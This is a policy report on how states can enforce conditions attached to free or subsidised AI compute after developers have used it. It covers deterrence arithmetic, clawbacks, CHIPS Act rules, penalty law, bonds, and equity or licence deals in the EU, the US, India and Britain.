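# Monitoring and enforcing conditions on state-provided AI compute after it has been used

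## Why conditions on public compute are hard to enforce once it has been used

Public compute is computing time on AI chips that a state provides to developers free or below the market price, on its own machines or on rented ones. EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers, gives access time free of charge. South Korea charges firms about 5 to 10 per cent of the market price, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. Britain offers selected startups up to 1 million GPU hours each, on the terms in Sovereign AI's *Procurement*. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. An allocation is a fixed amount of public compute awarded to one developer for a set period.

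Some conditions on public compute apply after the allocated time has run out, such as requirements to publish the model, admit auditors or refrain from selling abroad. These conditions are weak because the state provides the compute first and cannot take it back. It then has to rely on the developer's promise to comply later, sometimes years later, when the developer already has the finished model.

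### What training leaves behind

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to an AI model. During training, chips process the data and an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. Training uses more compute than any other part of development. Once it ends, the computing time has been used and cannot be taken back.

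Training leaves behind a file containing the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Whoever holds the file can run the model on other hardware, train it further or pass it on. Running it takes far fewer chips than training did, and cloud companies rent them out.

Chips are physical, so their owner can shut a user out. Sastry and colleagues think data, algorithms and trained models are inherently difficult to control, because they are easy to share and one person's copy takes nothing from another's. Their case for governing AI through compute rests on this difference. Conditions on what users do after training a model are hard to enforce because the state controls the chips but not the model's weights.

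### One allocation from application to later years

The Large AI Grand Challenge, an EU competition launched in November 2023, is old enough to follow from start to finish. Under the terms in AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, it was open only to small and medium-sized firms established in the EU, and only for civil applications. Each winner would get 250,000 euros and 2 million GPU hours to use within twelve months. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports 94 proposals and four winners, plus a fifth firm that received 800,000 hours on another machine. Each had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters (roughly, weights). One of the four winners was Tilde, a Latvian language technology company.

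The state checks the most at the application stage, when it can still withhold all of the compute. For its ordinary AI access route, EuroHPC JU (2024) put each proposal through an administrative check, a technical assessment by the supercomputer's host and a review by two independent experts. A proposal needed at least 3 out of 5 on each of three criteria and at least 10 in total. The call for proposals schedules only one check after the allocation, a final report.

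Until the account opens, the state holds all of the compute and can insist on signed terms. Tilde, by its own timeline, won in June 2024 and got access to LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, that September. Accepting the terms can be as simple as logging in, as in Britain's *AI open access call* (2026).

The state's leverage shrinks as a developer uses its allocation, because there is less compute left to withhold. For Tilde, this began when training started in March 2025. During use, a host can still meter the work, pause it or cut it off. It can also release the allocation in tranches. Under another British call, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, applicants get their full award only once they have shown that their use is feasible and scalable, for example by consuming 10,000 GPU hours. This tests whether the project works, but it can't test what the developer will do with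 a model that doesn't exist yet.

In September 2025 Tilde published the model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell it if they give credit. By then the 2 million GPU hours had been used, and the state could withhold only compute that it had not yet promised. Tilde did want more compute, and EuroHPC JU's *TildeLM Instruct* records a further 35,000 node hours on LUMI (a node is a server with several chips) to refine the same model from June 2025 to May 2026. This allocation began three months before the model was published, so the state did not use it to secure the release.

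In February 2026, Tilde put the model into its own translation product. The state can now withhold only future compute allocations, so its leverage depends largely on whether the developer still wants one.

Tilde did what it had agreed to do, but a winner's ownership can also change after the award. Unbabel, a Lisbon company, was another of the four winners. In August 2025, about fourteen months after the award, TransPerfect (2025), a New York translation company, announced that it had acquired Unbabel. Baker Botts (2025), a law firm that advised the buyer, lists the assets as Unbabel's AI platform and language models, its customer relationships and some of its staff. Neither account suggests a breach, and neither links the models to the European allocation. Applicants had to be established in the EU, and Unbabel was when it applied. But a state that picks a developer partly for where it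 is based may find, a year or so later, that another company owns the models and employs some of the staff.

### The usual conditions

The Grand Challenge emphasised open release more than any other condition. CORDIS wrote that winners would "have to" release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. The operators of LUMI wrote that winners "are expected to" do so. Tilde did more than either version required, but the softer verb and the "or" would both make it harder for a government to prove a breach. Under the "or", a developer could comply by publishing a paper and still withhold the weights.

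Unlike the other conditions, open release needs no further monitoring, because the developer cannot undo it after other people have copies. But it also weakens the other conditions, since a rule that keeps a model in the country or forbids its sale achieves little when anyone in the world can download the model.

Reporting is the most common and lightest duty. EuroHPC JU requires a final report within three months of the end of an allocation, and the lead investigator's employment contract must last through those three months. A group that sends no report risks disqualification from future calls. Applicants also promise not to use the results for military purposes. That promise has no end date, and the call details list no penalty for breaking it.

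Safety-testing conditions require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to let outsiders do so, before release and sometimes after each update. Domestic-use conditions require research, servers or customers to be located in the country that paid for the compute. Limits on sale bar the developer from transferring the weights, or the company itself, without the state's consent. All three can apply for years, so a developer can comply at first and stop later.

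The EU's next competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, had more demanding terms. It offered a single winner up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The terms required open weights and architecture, full alignment with the EU's AI Act, and applicants that were both EU-established and EU-controlled, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) reports that the winner is a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The control requirement would have excluded a firm that already had a foreign owner, but an entry requirement alone does not stop a European firm from coming under foreign ownership afterwards.

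### When a breach pays

Whether any of these conditions holds depends on what a breach is worth to the developer and what it is likely to cost. The standard way to set this out comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated law-breaking as an ordinary choice: people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from the other uses of their time and resources. In the model, an offender who gains Y and faces a punishment f with probability p can expect

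p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the value that the offender puts on money. For someone indifferent to risk this comes to Y − pf, so the offence pays whenever Y is larger than pf.

Two changes fit the idea to public compute. Becker's p is the chance of conviction. Here it splits in two, because a government may discover a breach and then let it pass. The punishment also splits in two, because a developer can lose money now and access to public compute later. So let:

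- G be the developer's gain from the breach, compared with keeping the condition;
- p be the chance that the state detects the breach;
- q be the chance that the state enforces the condition once it has detected the breach;
- S be the sanction;
- V be the value to the developer of the future access that it would lose.

The expected cost of a breach is p × q × (S + V), and the state deters the breach when

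p × q × (S + V) > G.

Suppose a state awards a compute allocation worth 50 million dollars on condition that the developer publishes the model's weights. The developer instead keeps them secret and sells access to the model, which earns it 200 million dollars more than publishing would have. If p and q are each one half, the state detects and punishes one breach in four. If the only sanction is repaying the grant, the expected penalty is 12.5 million dollars, so the developer still gains 187.5 million on average. To deter the breach, S and V together must exceed 800 million dollars, sixteen times the grant.

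The next table keeps the same invented grant and gain and varies the odds.

| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of enforcement (q) | Expected cost of repaying the grant | S + V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $50 million | $200 million |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $40.5 million | $247 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $12.5 million | $800 million |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.5 million | $4 billion |

As the top row shows, even if the state catches and punishes every breach, repayment costs 50 million dollars against a gain of 200 million. Better monitoring alone cannot deter a breach when the sanction is smaller than the gain. Reluctance to enforce raises the necessary sanction further. In the bottom row, where the chance of enforcement is one in ten, it runs into billions.

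The same arithmetic explains why the reporting duty probably works. If skipping a report saves a research group $10,000 of effort, and exclusion from future calls would cost it $1 million, then a chance of just over 1% that the state notices and excludes the group is enough to make reporting the better choice.

A grant-giver can only partly make up for catching few violations by setting larger penalties, because a startup with 20 million dollars in the bank can't pay 800 million, whatever its contract says. This limits how far it can apply Becker's conclusion that, since catching offenders costs money, the cheapest policy when they are indifferent to risk is to catch very few and punish them enormously. Becker also showed that offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the odds of punishment than to its size, and founders of AI companies may well enjoy risk.

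The test is rough in other ways. Developers act on their own guesses about the values, a sanction five years away counts for less than money today, and some companies keep promises even when breaking them would be more profitable. The test is still useful because anyone who proposes a condition has to say which of the five quantities it changes.

### Well-resourced developers

V and S lose most of their effect on a well-resourced developer, for which the public allocation is a small share of its compute and which can afford a penalty the size of the grant. A startup with 500 chips would need more than five months to use the 2 million GPU hours that Tilde received, while a company with 100,000 chips would need 20 hours. Such a company has a strong outside option, meaning what a developer can do without the state, such as using its own chips or renting from a cloud provider.

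Public machines are mostly smaller than that. The largest supercomputer in the EU's AI Factories programme has 25,000 advanced chips, according to the Council of the European Union, and the planned "gigafactories", which would cost 3 to 5 billion euros each, would have more than 100,000. According to another Council text, the next generation of frontier models is expected to need at least three to four times as many chips as the most powerful public facilities have. The think tank interface excludes frontier developers from its argument for public compute because it says they need extremely large and often private infrastructure.

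A condition on later conduct has to bind the developer as it will be later, when it may no longer need public compute. If public compute goes mainly to small firms that badly need it, V is large for those firms at first. Demand does look strong. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that Britain's programme drew over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months. But a startup whose model succeeds can raise money and buy its own chips, or a larger company can buy the startup. Success raises G and lowers V, so the condition is weakest for exactly the models the state would most like to influence.

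### Where the views part

People who want these conditions to bind disagree about what to rely on. The most familiar approach is to write repayment and penalties into the award and make S large. Others would have the state take shares, revenue rights or a licence at the start, so that it already owns something when the compute has been used. A third group would rely on V by making the next allocation depend on good conduct. Others would keep the weights on government or public machines, where a developer cannot simply take them. In the United States, the government could also require developers to certify their compliance, so that a false statement brings liability well beyond the grant. Some think that conditions on later conduct are the wrong tool, and that a state should secure what it wants before it releases the compute, or pass laws that bind every developer whether or not it took public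 money.

Much of the disagreement is over facts about p and q. The dispute about detection is over whether the cluster's logs and a developer's training records can tie a finished model to a public allocation, and whether auditors can see what the developer does with the model afterwards. The legal dispute is over whether the obligation still applies if the developer trains a new model from the old one, sells the company or moves abroad, which is often unclear. The last dispute is political, because a government that has spent public money and prestige on a national AI company may prefer not to act even when it knows the company has broken its commitments.

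## Demanding repayment and contractual penalties

When a developer breaks a condition, the simplest response is to ask for the money back. Lawyers call the right to do this a clawback, and it can cover shares or other rights as well as money. Supporters argue that clawbacks are fair because taxpayers paid in exchange for a promise, so a company that breaks it shouldn't keep the benefit. They also think many conditions fail because officials wrote them weakly.

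In *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of large technology companies, proposes binding conditions on federal support for data centres. The conditions would apply to grants, loans, tax breaks and faster permits. Agencies would have a duty to enforce them, and clawbacks would be automatic and proportionate to the breach. Agencies would check compliance against independent data, such as wage records and audited utility bills, rather than accept a company's own word. Companies that repeatedly broke the conditions would lose their support, have to repay it with interest and become ineligible for more.

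The AI Now Institute concludes that only stating a preference about how recipients should behave is too weak. Its evidence comes partly from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that put 39 billion dollars into incentives for US chip manufacturing. The Commerce Department could encourage recipients not to buy back their own shares, but BAE Systems won a 35 million dollar award in the middle of a multibillion-dollar buyback programme.

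In the deterrence test, independent data would raise p, the chance of detection, and a duty to enforce would raise q. Ineligibility adds V, the value of future access. But S, the sanction, stays close to the amount of the original support. The plan also relies on records that companies already produce for other reasons. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a model by a deadline, so an automatic clawback could work for that condition. There is no comparable record of who has received a private copy of the weights.

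### From a breach to a payment

Even an automatic clawback needs a procedure, because recipients normally have a right to answer before a government takes money back. The usual first step is to give the recipient a chance to correct the breach. Under eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, which covers US federal grants, an agency can do this by imposing specific conditions, such as extra reports or closer supervision.

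If that fails, the agency can use stronger remedies, listed on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations. It can hold back payments until the recipient corrects the problem, refuse to cover the costs involved, or suspend or end the award. It can also withhold new funding for the project and start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards generally. eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements Cost Principles and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2025) includes a section on objections, hearings and appeals, so the recipient can contest the finding.

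The agency then demands payment. According to CustomsMobile's *Collection of amounts due*, federal funds paid beyond what the recipient was entitled to are a debt to the government, which the agency must collect. If the recipient doesn't pay, the agency can deduct the debt from other federal money owed to the recipient (set-off). The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) explicitly allowed set-off 90 days after the demand, but the current text refers instead to government-wide collection standards. As a last resort, the Department of Justice can sue.

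This procedure works poorly for compute. The debt rule covers "Federal funds paid", but a developer that received chip time received no funds. Refusing to cover costs also achieves little if the developer never claimed any. An agency that gives out compute therefore has to state in the award how much the developer will owe after a breach.

The agreement also has to state how long the conditions last. Agencies formally close a grant once the work and paperwork are finished. Under CustomsMobile's *Post-closeout adjustments and continuing responsibilities*, an agency can still recover money after a later audit, but only if it makes its decision and notifies the recipient within the record retention period, generally three years from the final financial report. Duties concerning refunds, audits, property and records also continue after closure. A promise about how the developer will use a model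 is not among these duties, so it needs its own clause and end date.

The EU's model grant agreement, the standard contract for its cash grants, sets out a similar sequence. The granting authority tells the recipient how much it intends to recover and why, and the recipient has 30 days to respond. If the authority confirms its decision, it sends a debit note. It can collect an unpaid debt by deducting it from other payments due to the recipient, by calling on a financial guarantee, or by adopting a decision that national authorities enforce without rehearing the case. It can also reduce a grant in proportion to the seriousness of a breach.

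In the version for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, the authority can start an audit up to two years after the final payment, and most recipients must keep records for five years. Where the call provides for it, the authority can also object to certain transfers of results outside the EU and associated countries for up to four years after the project ends. This power to object is closer to what a compute award needs because it concerns what happens to the results rather than how the recipient spent the money.

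### The CHIPS Act clawbacks

The CHIPS Act goes further than ordinary grant law because its two main clawbacks restrict a company's later business even if the company spent its whole award properly. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, sets out the detailed rules in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023).

For ten years after the award, the Expansion Clawback bars the recipient from any significant transaction that materially expands chip manufacturing in a "foreign country of concern", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an existing plant may grow by up to 5 per cent over the ten years, or 10 per cent if it makes older types of chip. A new plant counts as an expansion unless it makes older chips mainly for the local market.

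For the term of the award, the Technology Clawback bars the recipient from knowingly engaging in joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" in areas the Secretary of Commerce has identified as sensitive. Research and licensing already under way can continue if the award agreement lists them.

A recipient planning a foreign expansion must notify the Secretary beforehand, even if it believes an exception applies, and its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice. The Secretary has 90 days from accepting the notice to reach an initial decision, not counting time the company spends gathering further information. The company then has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary has 60 days to answer. If the final decision goes against the company, it must abandon the deal and certify within 45 days that it has done so. The Secretary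 can also open a review without a notice, including on a tip from an outsider.

If the company has gone through with a forbidden expansion, or refuses to stop, it owes the full award. The Secretary can waive some or all of the repayment if the company signs and keeps a mitigation agreement, a new deal to reduce the security risk. The Secretary cannot waive repayment when the recipient itself breaks the Technology Clawback, because the Act requires recovery of the full amount. NIST turned down a request for a mitigation process for that reason. AI Now holds up this provision as a strong example.

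The final rule covers fewer related companies than the draft did. The draft defined an affiliate by a 50 per cent voting interest. The final rule instead applies the Expansion Clawback to the "affiliated group" in US tax law, which generally means 80 per cent ownership. Suppose a chipmaker owns 60 per cent of a company that builds a plant in China. The draft would have covered that company. The final rule generally doesn't, unless the chipmaker is itself a party to the transaction or general legal principles make it responsible for what the company does.

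NIST applied the Technology Clawback's basic ban only to the recipient and used the award agreement to cover the rest of the corporate family. It reasoned that a corporation could otherwise have one subsidiary collect the award while another did the forbidden research. The agreement can therefore let the Secretary recover up to the full award if any company under common control with the recipient does what the recipient may not. *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the resulting technology standard "amorphous" and notes that the final rule leaves more to negotiation with each recipient.

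There is no public record of Commerce using either clawback. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) identified no award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced by July 2026. The Government Accountability Office's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), published a month later, describes changes to 14 companies' manufacturing awards but no recovery under either provision. Commerce could have entered into a confidential mitigation agreement. It is also early, since the first final award came in September 2024 and its ten-year restriction runs until 2034.

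GAO describes a third kind of clawback, tied to the date by which a company must finish its project. A repayment clause has less force if the government is willing to change it. One company negotiated new clawback dates for two projects, which it now expects to finish two years late. Commerce dropped Intel's remaining milestones in exchange for shares.

Commerce expected few violations, if any, so the lack of recoveries may mean that the clawbacks deter them. It may also mean that nobody has looked hard for violations. MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program* reports a GAO finding that Commerce relied mainly on risk documents from before the awards and lacked documented procedures for monitoring fraud controls afterwards.

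The CHIPS clawbacks are easier to enforce than a condition on a trained model, whose weights can be copied in minutes without any construction. NIST thought a forbidden expansion would probably be noticed, because a chip plant takes years to build and the trade press follows the industry closely. It chose to measure growth by added cleanroom space partly because this is easier to monitor than output.

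Commerce also pays in stages. By April 2026 it had paid out about 42 per cent of its direct funding, and it can suspend payments as soon as it makes an initial finding of breach, which leaves it less money to recover. A state that provides compute, by contrast, has usually handed over all of it before a condition on later conduct starts to matter.

### Putting a price on computing time

Repayment is harder to calculate for compute than for a cash grant because the parties have to agree on what an hour was worth, and the answer can vary more than tenfold. Suppose, using invented prices, that a company received 2 million GPU hours. If a cloud company would have charged $2.50 an hour, the market value is $5 million. If the chips, building, staff and power cost the state $1.50 an hour, its full cost is $3 million. If the machine would otherwise have stood idle, the state's extra cost might be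 $0.15 an hour for electricity, or $300,000 in total.

Market price is the best default for valuing the compute because it measures what the developer saved. The state must use the price on a stated date, since rental prices change, and should subtract any fee the developer paid. The state's own cost is easier to prove from its accounts, but the developer can argue that the state would have bought the machine anyway. That argument is weak where a programme turns applicants away, because another project then went without those hours.

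A third option is to demand a share of the model's value. If the model is worth $100 million and public compute made up a fifth of the cost of creating it, the developer would owe $20 million. This follows the developer's gain much better than the other methods because the sum rises with the model's success. But the two sides, already in a dispute, would have to value a model that may never have been for sale and divide the credit for it between public compute, private compute, data and staff.

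The practical solution is for the award agreement to include a schedule that sets a price per hour for each type of chip, less any fees, plus interest from the date of use. By contrast, interest under the CHIPS rule runs only from the Secretary's final notice of a violation. If a developer repays 50 million dollars eight years after receiving it, with no interest for those years, the repayment is worth only about 34 million dollars in award-year money at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

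### When courts refuse to enforce a penalty

A government can probably enforce a demand that a developer repay the market price of the compute, because the developer is only returning the value of what it received. Larger sums are harder to enforce, because courts in the US and Britain allow the parties to a contract to fix damages in advance but refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty.

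US courts usually apply the test in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. The agreed sum must be reasonable given the loss the parties expected or the loss that occurred, and given how hard the loss is to prove. Similar limits apply to the government's own contracts. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a supplier of dried eggs had them inspected later than its contract required but still in time for shipment. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreed damages because the lateness could not have caused the government any loss.

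When a developer withholds a promised model, the state's loss is real but hard to measure, which is a reason to agree on a sum in advance. One reasonable estimate of the loss is the cost of training a substitute, including staff and data, which might be two or three times the cost of the compute. A penalty of ten times the compute cost would need much better evidence.

British courts are more willing to enforce sums agreed in advance for breach of contract. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum was out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Makdessi had sold a large stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. The court upheld a clause that ended his right to later instalments of the price when he broke that promise. In a companion case, it upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in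 a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing directly, because the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing spaces for other drivers. A government could argue that it has a legitimate interest, beyond any financial loss, in the public getting the model or in keeping sensitive weights in the country. That would support demanding a multiple of the grant, though nobody can say in advance how large a multiple.

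Careful drafting can avoid part of the problem, because the British rule against penalties applies only to sums that fall due on a breach. A state could sell the compute on credit at market price and cancel the debt once the developer has met its conditions. A developer that failed to meet them would owe an ordinary price rather than a penalty. Courts look at the substance of such deals, so they would probably not enforce a "price" of ten times the market rate. A legislature can also set a multiple in a statute, as Congress has done with triple damages for false claims.

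### Repayment at one, three and ten times the grant

In the previous section's example, the allocation is worth $50 million and the developer gains $200 million by keeping its model secret. The next table shows the effect of larger repayments, leaving out V.

| Repayment | Expected cost if every breach is punished | Expected cost if 81% are punished | Expected cost if 25% are punished | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
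|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × grant ($50 million) | $50 million | $40.5 million | $12.5 million | Cannot deter |
| 3 × grant ($150 million) | $150 million | $121.5 million | $37.5 million | Cannot deter |
| 10 × grant ($500 million) | $500 million | $405 million | $125 million | More than 40% |

Demanding triple repayment does not deter breaches, even with perfect monitoring. Demanding ten times the repayment deters them only if the state detects and punishes more than two in five, and it is also the multiple courts are most likely to reject.

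Repayment deters more easily when the developer gains less from the breach. If the developer saves 5 million dollars by turning auditors away, simple repayment deters when the chance of punishment is above 10 per cent, and triple repayment when it is above about 3 per cent. Clawbacks therefore suit duties such as reporting, admitting auditors and publishing on time, where the gain from a breach is small compared with the grant. They suit a ban on selling a very successful model much less well.

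A state could try to make the developer hand over whatever it earned from the breach, which would remove the need to guess a multiple. But if even one breach in ten goes unpunished, a developer indifferent to risk still comes out ahead on average, because it can lose no more than it gained.

### Firms that cannot pay and firms that can

Penalties set at large multiples of the grant also put off honest applicants. Suppose a startup receives a grant of compute worth 5 million dollars and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it will break a condition by accident, or that officials will wrongly conclude it has. If the penalty is ten times the grant, that risk costs the startup 1 million dollars on average, a fifth of the grant's value. Its lenders and investors may be even more worried. Vague conditions, such as a duty to test a model "adequately", make the problem worse. AI Now's proportional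 clawbacks would partly address it, because a late report would cost the startup far less than a forbidden sale.

If a small firm owes ten times its grant, it will probably go bankrupt. The state then becomes one creditor among several, and an administrator may sell the model to the highest bidder, which could be the kind of buyer the condition was meant to exclude. Officials can foresee this, so they may hesitate to demand payment, which would lower q. Even for large chipmakers, NIST acknowledged that recovering an award might affect their willingness or ability to keep building in the United States.

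Large firms can repay an award, but they may treat repayment as the price of a breach. The Congressional Research Service puts Samsung's award at 12.8 per cent of its expected investment in two Texas sites, so a full clawback would cost it about an eighth of its planned spending there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that 4 per cent or less seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron have both brought their awards below that share by promising to invest more of their own money. Taxpayers get more investment per dollar, but the threat of repayment weakens, because a company would accept losing 4 per cent if a breach raised the project's value by 5 per cent.

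### Bonds and money held in escrow

The state can collect security before it provides the compute, so that repayment doesn't depend on the developer being solvent years later. With a performance bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay the state a fixed sum if the developer defaults, and then recovers the money from the developer. With escrow, the developer deposits its own money with a third party, which returns it when the conditions end. Some bank guarantees pay on demand, so any dispute over the breach takes place after the state has the money.

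Coal mining is a useful precedent because a mining company, like a recipient of state-provided compute, has taken what it wanted before its last obligation falls due. A 1977 US law requires a company to post a bond before it digs, and the company gets the bond back in stages as it restores the land. Regulators let some large companies guarantee themselves, without a bank or insurer, based on their balance sheets. Several of the largest then went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, while they still had mines to restore. A company's own promise to pay is therefore a poor substitute for a third party's, even when the company looks rich.

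The difficulty for startups is cost. If a bond costs 2 per cent a year, security of 50 million dollars for five years costs 5 million, a tenth of the grant in the example. A startup may be able to bear that, but an insurer would probably want collateral from a young company with few assets. Escrow is harder still, because a startup with 50 million dollars to spare could have rented the chips itself. A state could let the deposit grow over time by having the developer pay in a percentage of the model's revenue until the conditions expire. The sum at risk would then rise with the gain from a breach, although a developer planning a breach could try to earn the money elsewhere.

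Escrow can also shift the burden of proof to the developer. If the agreement returns the money only when the developer shows that it has published the weights or admitted the auditors, the state doesn't need to discover a breach, and p is close to 1. This works for things a developer must do but badly for things it must not do, because no document can prove that a company never gave anyone a copy of a file.

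Requiring a deposit or bond doesn't remove the limits on how much the state can demand. Courts can also treat the loss of an excessive deposit as a penalty. A bond equal to the value of the grant makes payment more certain, but otherwise deters no more than having to repay the same amount. A well-resourced developer could post a $50 million bond, break the condition and let the state keep the money.

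## Holding shares, revenue rights or licences from the start

Even with a bond or deposit, the state has to decide that a breach has happened and then defend that decision. It can avoid some of this by taking something of lasting value when it provides the compute, such as shares in the developer or a licence to use the model. The state then has its return whether or not the developer keeps its promises, without going to court.

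One argument for taking shares is fairness. The economist Mariana Mazzucato argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that taxpayers carry much of the risk of new technology and should share in the profits when it succeeds. Shares are also practical, because a startup that could never post a $50 million bond can still issue them. They gain value as the company does, so nobody has to work out years later how much of the model's value came from public compute. But if the company fails, its shareholders get paid last.

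### What each asset yields and controls

| Asset | What the state gets | What conduct it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | Dividends, and part of the price if someone buys the company | Whatever the state's votes can carry or block |
| Convertible debt, which turns into shares later, often at the next funding round | Shares, once it converts | Usually nothing before conversion, unless the contract adds a veto |
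| Warrant triggered by a breach: a right to buy new shares at a fixed price if a stated event happens | Nothing if the developer complies, cheap shares if it doesn't | Any event that the contract can define and the state can detect |
| Revenue share | A percentage of sales, often up to a cap | Nothing directly, though the state gets to see sales figures |
| Government-use licence | Free use of the model | None of the developer's other conduct |
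| Reversion of rights | Ownership of the model or its patents after a stated event | The stated event, as far as courts can stop the developer using copies it still has |

A licence works best when the state mainly wants to use the model itself. In Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*, Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's IT ministry, said that developers could make money from models built with state support, but that the government would keep "full autonomy" to use them for the public good. The United States has a similar rule for inventions made with federal research money. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the inventor's employer can own the invention, and the government gets a permanent free licence to use it. Model weights may not count as an invention, so a compute award needs its own licence clause. The state also needs a copy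 of the weights, because a licence is of little use if only the developer has them.

Reversion is harsher, and US courts have allowed it. In *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004), a small company developing a protective mask for the Army failed to report a welding invention in the way its contract required, and a federal appeals court let the government take ownership of the invention. Reversion suits patents because a patent is a legal right that can be transferred on paper. With a model, the former owner may still have the weights on its servers, so the state would again have to look for breaches. Reversion would still hurt a developer that wanted to sell openly, because few large customers would buy a model that legally belonged to a government.

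### India's debentures and unsigned agreements

India has tried to exchange compute for shares. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, subsidises chips that developers rent from approved cloud companies. By August 2026 it had backed 20 proposals for new models and 237 projects needing compute, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

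The programme started without fixed terms for the shares. Its call for proposals, quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*, offered grants or compute credits first. The state might "subsequently" invest in return for equity, through mechanisms both sides would have to agree on. This loses much of the advantage of holding an asset from the start, because a developer that has already used the compute can refuse or hold out for better terms.

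Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, gave the state compulsorily convertible debentures in return for subsidised chips. These are a form of debt that must be converted into shares rather than repaid in cash. Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reported in June 2026 that the government would probably end up with 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam, in a funding round that valued the company at about $1.5 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $15 million to $30 million. An official told The Economic Times that the state's support had to be reflected in some form of "value capture".

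The IT company HCLTech led the same round with $150 million, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). Andhrajyothy's *సర్వం ఏఐలో హెచ్‌సీఎల్‌ టెక్‌కు వాటా* (2026) puts HCLTech's stake at 10.46 per cent, at least five times the stake the state expected.

If convertible debt is for a fixed sum and converts at the price of the next funding round, the state's percentage stake falls as the company's value rises. A $15 million debenture would become 10 per cent of a company worth $150 million but 1 per cent of one worth $1.5 billion. The stake is worth the same in both cases, but the state gets a smaller share of the votes in the more successful company. The state has no votes before conversion, because Indian company law forbids debentures with voting rights.

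There is no public report that Sarvam's debentures have converted. In August 2026 the company raised a further $75 million from investors including the chipmaker Nvidia, as Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*.

Other companies had not got as far as Sarvam. In May 2026 at least five of the twelve organisations chosen to build large models still had no signed agreement, although the government had already made compute available. Indian press reports describe a framework in which 40 per cent of the state's support is a grant, 60 per cent is recoverable, and the state can take no more than 10 per cent of a company's shares. One company declined to start until the two sides had settled the terms. It was probably right to wait, since a company that trains first doesn't know how large a stake it will have to give up. The government's bargaining position also weakened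 as companies used compute without signed agreements.

The 60 per cent also depends on how the two sides value the compute. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) lists a winning bid of 170 rupees an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, against a market price of 480 rupees. The IT ministry offered to cover up to 40 per cent of the cost. With the full subsidy, the state spends 68 rupees an hour and the developer pays 102, which is 378 rupees less than the market price. A share deal based on the developer's savings would give the state more than five times as many shares as one based on the state's spending.

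At least one more of the twelve has since reached some kind of deal. Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026) reported on 1 December that the programme had led an investment in Soket, another Bengaluru startup. About $21 million of the total was compute and storage and $6 million was private money, according to *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Neither report gives the size of the state's shareholding. If the reported framework applied, $12.6 million of the compute would be recoverable. Taking all of that in shares would keep the state within its 10 per cent cap only if Soket was worth at least $126 million. There is no public report that all the other companies have signed.

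Soket has also published its model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially, so a special licence for the government would add nothing. CFi.CN reports that the company is discussing more than $200 million of new funding. If new investors took a third of the company, a 10 per cent state holding would shrink to under 7 per cent unless the state put in more money.

### Britain's right to invest later

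Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which gave compute to six startups in April 2026, asks for less. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* says the fund agreed rights of first refusal with "a number of" the startups. Such a right usually lets the holder match another investor's offer before the company accepts it. The announcement presents these rights as a way to ensure that the public captures value from the compute.

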